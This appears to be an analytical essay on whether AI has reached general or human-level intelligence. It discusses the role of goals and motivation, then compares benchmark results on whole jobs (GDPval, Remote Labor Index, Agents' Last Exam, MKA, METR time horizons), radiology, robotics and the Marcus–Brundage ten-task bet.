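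Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, say that intelligence does not require autonomy. The cases of Laplane's patients support this view. A patient who can answer a doctor's questions presumably remains intelligent after the doctor leaves. But a patient who sits still all day will not start a business or prove a theorem, so losing motivation can prevent a person from achieving things even if it leaves ability intact.

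Some definitions of intelligence appear to make motivation essential. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000, so doing well in simple environments counts for more.

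By this definition, a system that never pursued anything could score well only by luck. But the reward comes from the environment, so the agent doesn't have to choose its own goals or feel anything about them. Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are, and here they are the goals of whoever designed the environment. The definition therefore requires steering towards outcomes, which current agents do, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligence needs feelings or self-chosen goals.

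The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated intelligence from goals more explicitly in his 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent system could, for example, devote itself to counting grains of sand. Bostrom concluded that we can't expect an intelligent machine to be benevolent, but the thesis also counts against the idea that only a creature with human desires could be very capable. There are exceptions, since a system whose main goal was to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also doesn't show that a system could be highly capable with no goals at all.

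Felt wanting is the hardest kind of motivation to connect with capability. If an agent checks its work, tries again after a failure and finishes the job, it isn't clear what a feeling of determination would add. A sceptic could reply that feelings make people persist when nobody is rewarding them, as Wiles did for seven years. If so, agents without feelings should give up on long, unrewarded projects or drift away from them, which researchers can test by watching agents over months.

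### Who supplies the goal

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent to find out why her Tuesday sales have fallen. She has already noticed the drop, decided that it matters more than the broken dishwasher, and indicated what would count as an answer. The agent may do the rest better than an accountant would, but she deserves some of the credit for the result.

Nearly all benchmarks supply both the problem and the rule for scoring it, so the system doesn't have to come up with either. ARC-AGI-3 is a partial exception because players have to discover how to win, but they don't have to decide whether winning is worthwhile. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that users can also supply some of the effort. If urging a model to try hard improves its writing, its score reflects both the model and the person who wrote the prompt.

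People are also given the problem in exams, and most employees spend much of their time on goals that someone else chose. If the owner asks an accountant and an agent the same question about Tuesdays, the comparison is fair because both got the same help. It would be unfair to compare the agent with someone who noticed the problem unaided, as a good manager would.

Choosing the problem can be a large part of the skill in research. OpenAI's agents didn't choose the Navier–Stokes problem, but that choice took little insight, because the problem was already on the list of Millennium Prize Problems. Thinking of a good question that isn't on any list is harder. One could test this ability in the restaurant by giving a manager and an agent the same accounts without any question, and comparing how many problems worth fixing each finds.

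## How do current systems perform on whole jobs?

Most AI tests leave out work like that of a restaurant manager who spots a problem in the accounts that nobody asked about. A task, such as explaining why Tuesday sales have fallen, has a stated goal and an end. A job also includes finding out what people want, choosing which work to do, coordinating with others, checking the results and answering for them if they are wrong. An AI system could therefore write better reports than the manager and still be unable to replace her.

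### What radiologists do besides reading scans

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions, and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

AI has become good at reading some scans. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in the AI group only one read those that the system rated as low-risk. The AI group's radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. According to results published in January 2026, this group also had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, so the lighter workload doesn't seem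 to have led to more missed cancers.

General-purpose models did worse than specialist radiologists on unusual cases. On Radiology's Last Exam, a 2025 test of 50 difficult scans, specialists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% a few months later, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap further.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They spent much of the rest on things like supervising scans, teaching, and talking to other doctors. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else, each patient would take 64% as much of a radiologist's time, and the same staff could handle about 56% more patients (1/0.64 = 1.56). A hospital would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than 56%.

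The number of doctors employed to read scans is a poor measure of how well AI reads them, because ageing populations need more scans, and regulators and insurers influence whether a machine may read one alone. Legal arrangements also partly determine who is responsible for the result. In 2018, American regulators approved an AI system, IDx-DR, to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, and its maker accepted liability for its errors.

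### Work that experts prefer

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models produce the kind of document or file that a professional might give to a client or boss. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience. Other experts compare a model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's version or call it a tie. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%.

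On GDPval, the best models were approaching the quality of professionals' work in October 2025. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4, which is clearly ahead of the professionals. The results table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September doesn't include GDPval.

A high score on a test like GDPval is evidence that AI can do valuable work, but weaker evidence that it can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, expect progress on such tests to go along with practical usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, they say, a high score would not mean that AI could automate the whole profession. In GDPval, for example, someone has already decided what the client needs and collected the files.

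### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on complete freelance projects. The 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

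The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. The Decoder gave 16.1%, because evaluators covered only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. No score for Astra seems to be public.

Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% probably comes from a better setup rather than better models. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on each project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and use more than 30 professional applications, and it got feedback from a second agent that played a demanding client. The newer setup is a fairer test of what AI can do.

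Professionals can often spot the failures easily. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. The Center thinks AI judges fail because proper checking requires opening the files in professional software, which is also hard for the AI systems doing the projects. An employer who relied on AI to check AI's work would also end up accepting work that people would reject.

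The standard is also demanding. Each project had to meet a professional standard to be included, so humans score 100% by definition. We don't know how often a second freelancer with the same brief would match the first, but the rate could be well below 100%. But the index excludes projects that need direct contact with the client, so it doesn't test the work of finding out what the client wants.

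### Two scores for the same exam

In July 2026, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reported that AI models had scored below 25% on Agents' Last Exam. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 59.3% on the same exam. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that AI performance more than doubled over the summer.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on projects submitted by experts, who had already completed them over days or weeks. The projects cover 55 fields and range from calculating legal fees to simulating how plastic fills a mould. Wherever possible, a program compares the agent's files with the expert's. The results include a pass rate, which counts only tasks with full credit, and a mean score, which includes partial credit. If an agent gets 100, 80, 60 and 0 on four tasks, its pass rate is 25% and its mean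 score is 60%.

The July figure was a pass rate. GPT-5.5, the best system in the original paper, fully passed 24% of the tasks. OpenAI's 59.3% matches Astra's mean score on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. The tasks have also changed. The paper used 152 public tasks and the leaderboard 147, while Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has a newer set of 122.

| Model | Tasks | Pass rate | Mean score |
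|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 147 | 26.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 147 | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 122 (v1.1) | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Astra's pass rate was 7.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's on the same tasks, and it rose another 8.4 points when the tasks changed. Changing the tasks therefore made at least as much difference as changing the model. GPT-6.2 Astra now has the highest pass rate on the new set, at 47.5%. That is only 0.6 points above Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate, so the 5.5-point lead that OpenAI advertised presumably refers to the mean score.

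The mean score is the better measure when someone will correct the system's work, because it gives partial credit. A partly correct financial model, for example, may save an accountant several hours. If nobody is going to fix the mistakes, only the pass rate matters.

AI systems have also improved on the 38 hardest tasks. In June, the average pass rate on these tasks was below 1%, and the best systems passed one. On the 147-task leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 passed six of the 38 and Astra passed four.

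Sun and colleagues also found that about three quarters of one system's failures (Claude Opus 4.7's) came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and far fewer from carrying out a good plan badly. Agents also tended to write their own quick scripts where a professional would have used specialist software. People learn that sort of thing in their first months in a profession, and lacking it hurts performance on the whole job as well as on individual tasks.

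### A long checklist

The newest of these tests is *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026 and Artificial Analysis hosts. It has 200 tasks from 83 occupations in which the agent has to look at things such as floor plans, medical scans and maps. In one task, the agent gets nine files about Nottingham and has to write a report ranking the five council buildings best suited to solar panels.

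MKA tests vision, which GDPval largely does not. When Singh and colleagues removed Gemini 4 Carbon's image-viewing tool, its GDPval score didn't change, but its score on MKA's harder criteria fell by about six points. That drop understates the role of vision, because the model could still extract some information from the images by writing programs. This worked fairly well on clean drawings but failed on photographs and medical images.

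An expert writes a checklist for each task, with about 71 requirements on average, and gives each requirement a weight w from 1 to 5. An AI grader then decides whether the work meets it (c = 1) or not (c = 0). The score for a task is

score = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Of the four models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 73.3% on all requirements and 56.6% on the harder ones. Astra scored lowest. The harder requirements are those that earlier models had not mastered, so the low score on them partly reflects how they were chosen.

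Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* rightly warns that 56.6% is not the share of projects finished without a mistake. A score of 73.3% on 71 equally weighted requirements, for example, would leave about 19 unmet. The article also claims a specialist would need three to eight hours for each task. But according to Singh and colleagues, that time also included collecting the files and writing the checklist, so the work alone must take less.

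The AI grader agreed with human experts on 96.2% of judgements in a check of 50 tasks, far more often than the AI judge of freelance projects did. This is probably because an expert has already decided what good work looks like and MKA's checklists state the correct values, so the grader only has to compare the work against them.

The four tests differ so much in what they measure that nobody should rank their scores against each other.

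| Test | What the AI has to do | Human reference | Latest top score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce a well-specified piece of work | A professional's version, compared blind | 83% at least as good (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project | The freelancer's finished work | 15.8% at least as good (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete a long computer-based project | An expert's finished work | 47.5% fully correct (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
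| MKA | Combine many visual files into one piece of work | An expert's checklist | 73.3% of all requirements, 56.6% of the harder ones (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

All four give the agent a brief, but none includes a colleague who answers emails late or a client who changes her mind. AutomationBench comes a little closer to ordinary office work. *ShellBench* (2026) describes it as a set of business workflows across 47 simulated applications, with misleading records and company rules that the agent must take into account. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on it, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is fast progress, but an employee who got that much routine office work wrong would soon lose the job.

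AI seems to be improving across many kinds of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They found that AI improved gradually on many tasks at once, with little sign of it suddenly mastering one small group of tasks while the rest stayed out of reach.

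### How long a task can AI do?

METR, an organization that tests what AI can do on its own, measures tasks by how long they take people. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same ones. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes.

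News reports usually quote the 50% horizon because it is longer, but the 80% horizon is closer to what an employer would want to know. Both horizons refer to how long a task takes a human, not how long the model works, so a model may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

In 2026, models began to succeed on too many of METR's tasks for the test to measure them well. To estimate the horizon h, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time. If the model succeeds on most of even the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate drops to half, and a few tasks can change the estimate by hours. METR (2026) added more tasks in January and announced that it would need further changes to keep up. In May it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that estimates beyond 16 hours were unreliable with its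 current tasks. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one.

A 16-hour horizon is also a limited measure of how well a model can do a job, because the people METR times are usually new to the project. In METR's original study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. So a model with a 16-hour horizon may only be able to do work that would take an experienced employee a few hours.

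For some kinds of work, how long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, AI does no worse on projects that took freelancers longer. Current models can write a large program in minutes but can't reliably transcribe a short piece of music.

### Research

OpenAI says that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures.

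The average also combines very different success rates. In *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex programming of the systems that run finished models. A company could therefore raise the overall figure by giving its agents more training runs to check. OpenAI says that people are still central to AI development. Even if its agents completed all these tasks, someone would still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

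The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 were far more impressive than a few hours of laboratory work, but a computer could check them, and economics papers can't be checked that way. In November 2026, The Economist looked at AI-written and human economics papers and warned that the error checks on the two groups were not comparable. If one group is checked more strictly, it will seem to contain more mistakes even if its papers are just as good. A fair comparison would have the same reviewers judge both groups without knowing who or what wrote each paper.

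### Work that needs a body

A system that only works on a computer can't do the physical part of a plumber's or a nurse's job. Robots can do some physical work, with the best results so far in driving. A 2025 study of Waymo's driverless taxis covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo's own researchers led the study, but it was peer-reviewed. This is strong evidence that a machine can be better than people at the central part of a driver's job. But the taxis use a system trained for driving, and they don't do other parts of the job, such as helping passengers with their luggage.

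Factory robots still mostly do one task each. The company Figure says its human-shaped robots spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. That work is useful, but a new employee could learn it in a morning and switch to another task the same day.

Homes are harder because each one is different. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household chores, such as tidying a room or cooking, and the winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit. The simulation also leaves out many problems found in real kitchens, such as sticky drawers and wet plates.

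These robotics results are from 2025, and the field is moving quickly, so robots may be considerably better by now. Still, there seems to be no public evidence of a robot that could take over from a plumber, who has to find a problem behind a wall in an unfamiliar house, then reach it and fix it. This matters a great deal for the claim that AI can do all human work, but much less for the narrower claim that AI surpasses people at cognitive work.

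### Ten tasks for AGI

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. AGI Society notes that they regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. In shortened form, the tasks are:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and answer questions about the characters' motives.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
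3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
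9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Nobody seems to have published an agreed count of how many of the tasks AI has completed, and their wording leaves a lot of room for argument. The proof of the Navier–Stokes result is a reasonable candidate for the ninth task, although people chose the problem. Astra has translated very long proofs into Lean, but not always faithfully. It did extremely well in the ARC games, but those are much simpler than most commercial video games and don't require quick reactions.

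A generous judge might credit current systems with those three tasks, and perhaps with following novels and films too. A strict judge could reject all five, because the tasks cover "any" proof and "almost any" game, and nobody has tested that. The Pulitzer and Oscar tasks have no widely accepted example. Even a fairly generous count therefore comes to about five, short of eight.

One objection is that no single person could do most of the ten tasks either. Nearly every adult can follow a film and a novel, and many could also learn a new game and write a careful obituary, which makes four. A good lawyer could add the legal briefs, and a lawyer who was also an excellent programmer might get to six. Nobody has won all three of a Pulitzer, an Oscar for screenwriting and a Nobel Prize in science.

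I think the objection is right if someone uses the list to show that AI falls short of people, but Marcus and Brundage made a different claim, that passing eight would be strong evidence of generality. This can be true even if no human could pass. A system that passed eight would have an extremely broad range, and one that passed five might still have a broader range than anyone alive.

The easy tasks are also more informative than the hard ones, which almost no one can do. A model that couldn't follow a film that a twelve-year-old can follow would have a serious gap. Researchers could test for this fairly cheaply by showing new films to a hundred people and a few models on the day they come out, and asking them all the same questions.
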